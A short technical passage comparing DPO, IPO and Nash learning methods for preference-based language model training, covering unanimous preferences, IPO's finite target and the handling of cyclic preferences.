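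When training is short, unanimous preferences harm DPO less than the theory suggests. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, each UltraFeedback pair had only one recorded preference and was therefore unanimous, yet DPO still matched IPO. IPO's finite target is more useful when a developer plans many passes over a small dataset or can't evaluate checkpoints during training, but only if the run can reach that target. At τ = 0.001, IPO offers almost no more protection than DPO.

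Cyclic preferences remain the least tested case. None of these comparisons used data with known cycles, and on ordinary summaries online DPO beat Nash-MD-PG 52% of the time. The argument for Nash learning on cyclic data is therefore based on theory and small synthetic games. A developer who expects cycles should label new samples with a model that compares two responses directly, because a reward model removes the cycles before policy training begins.
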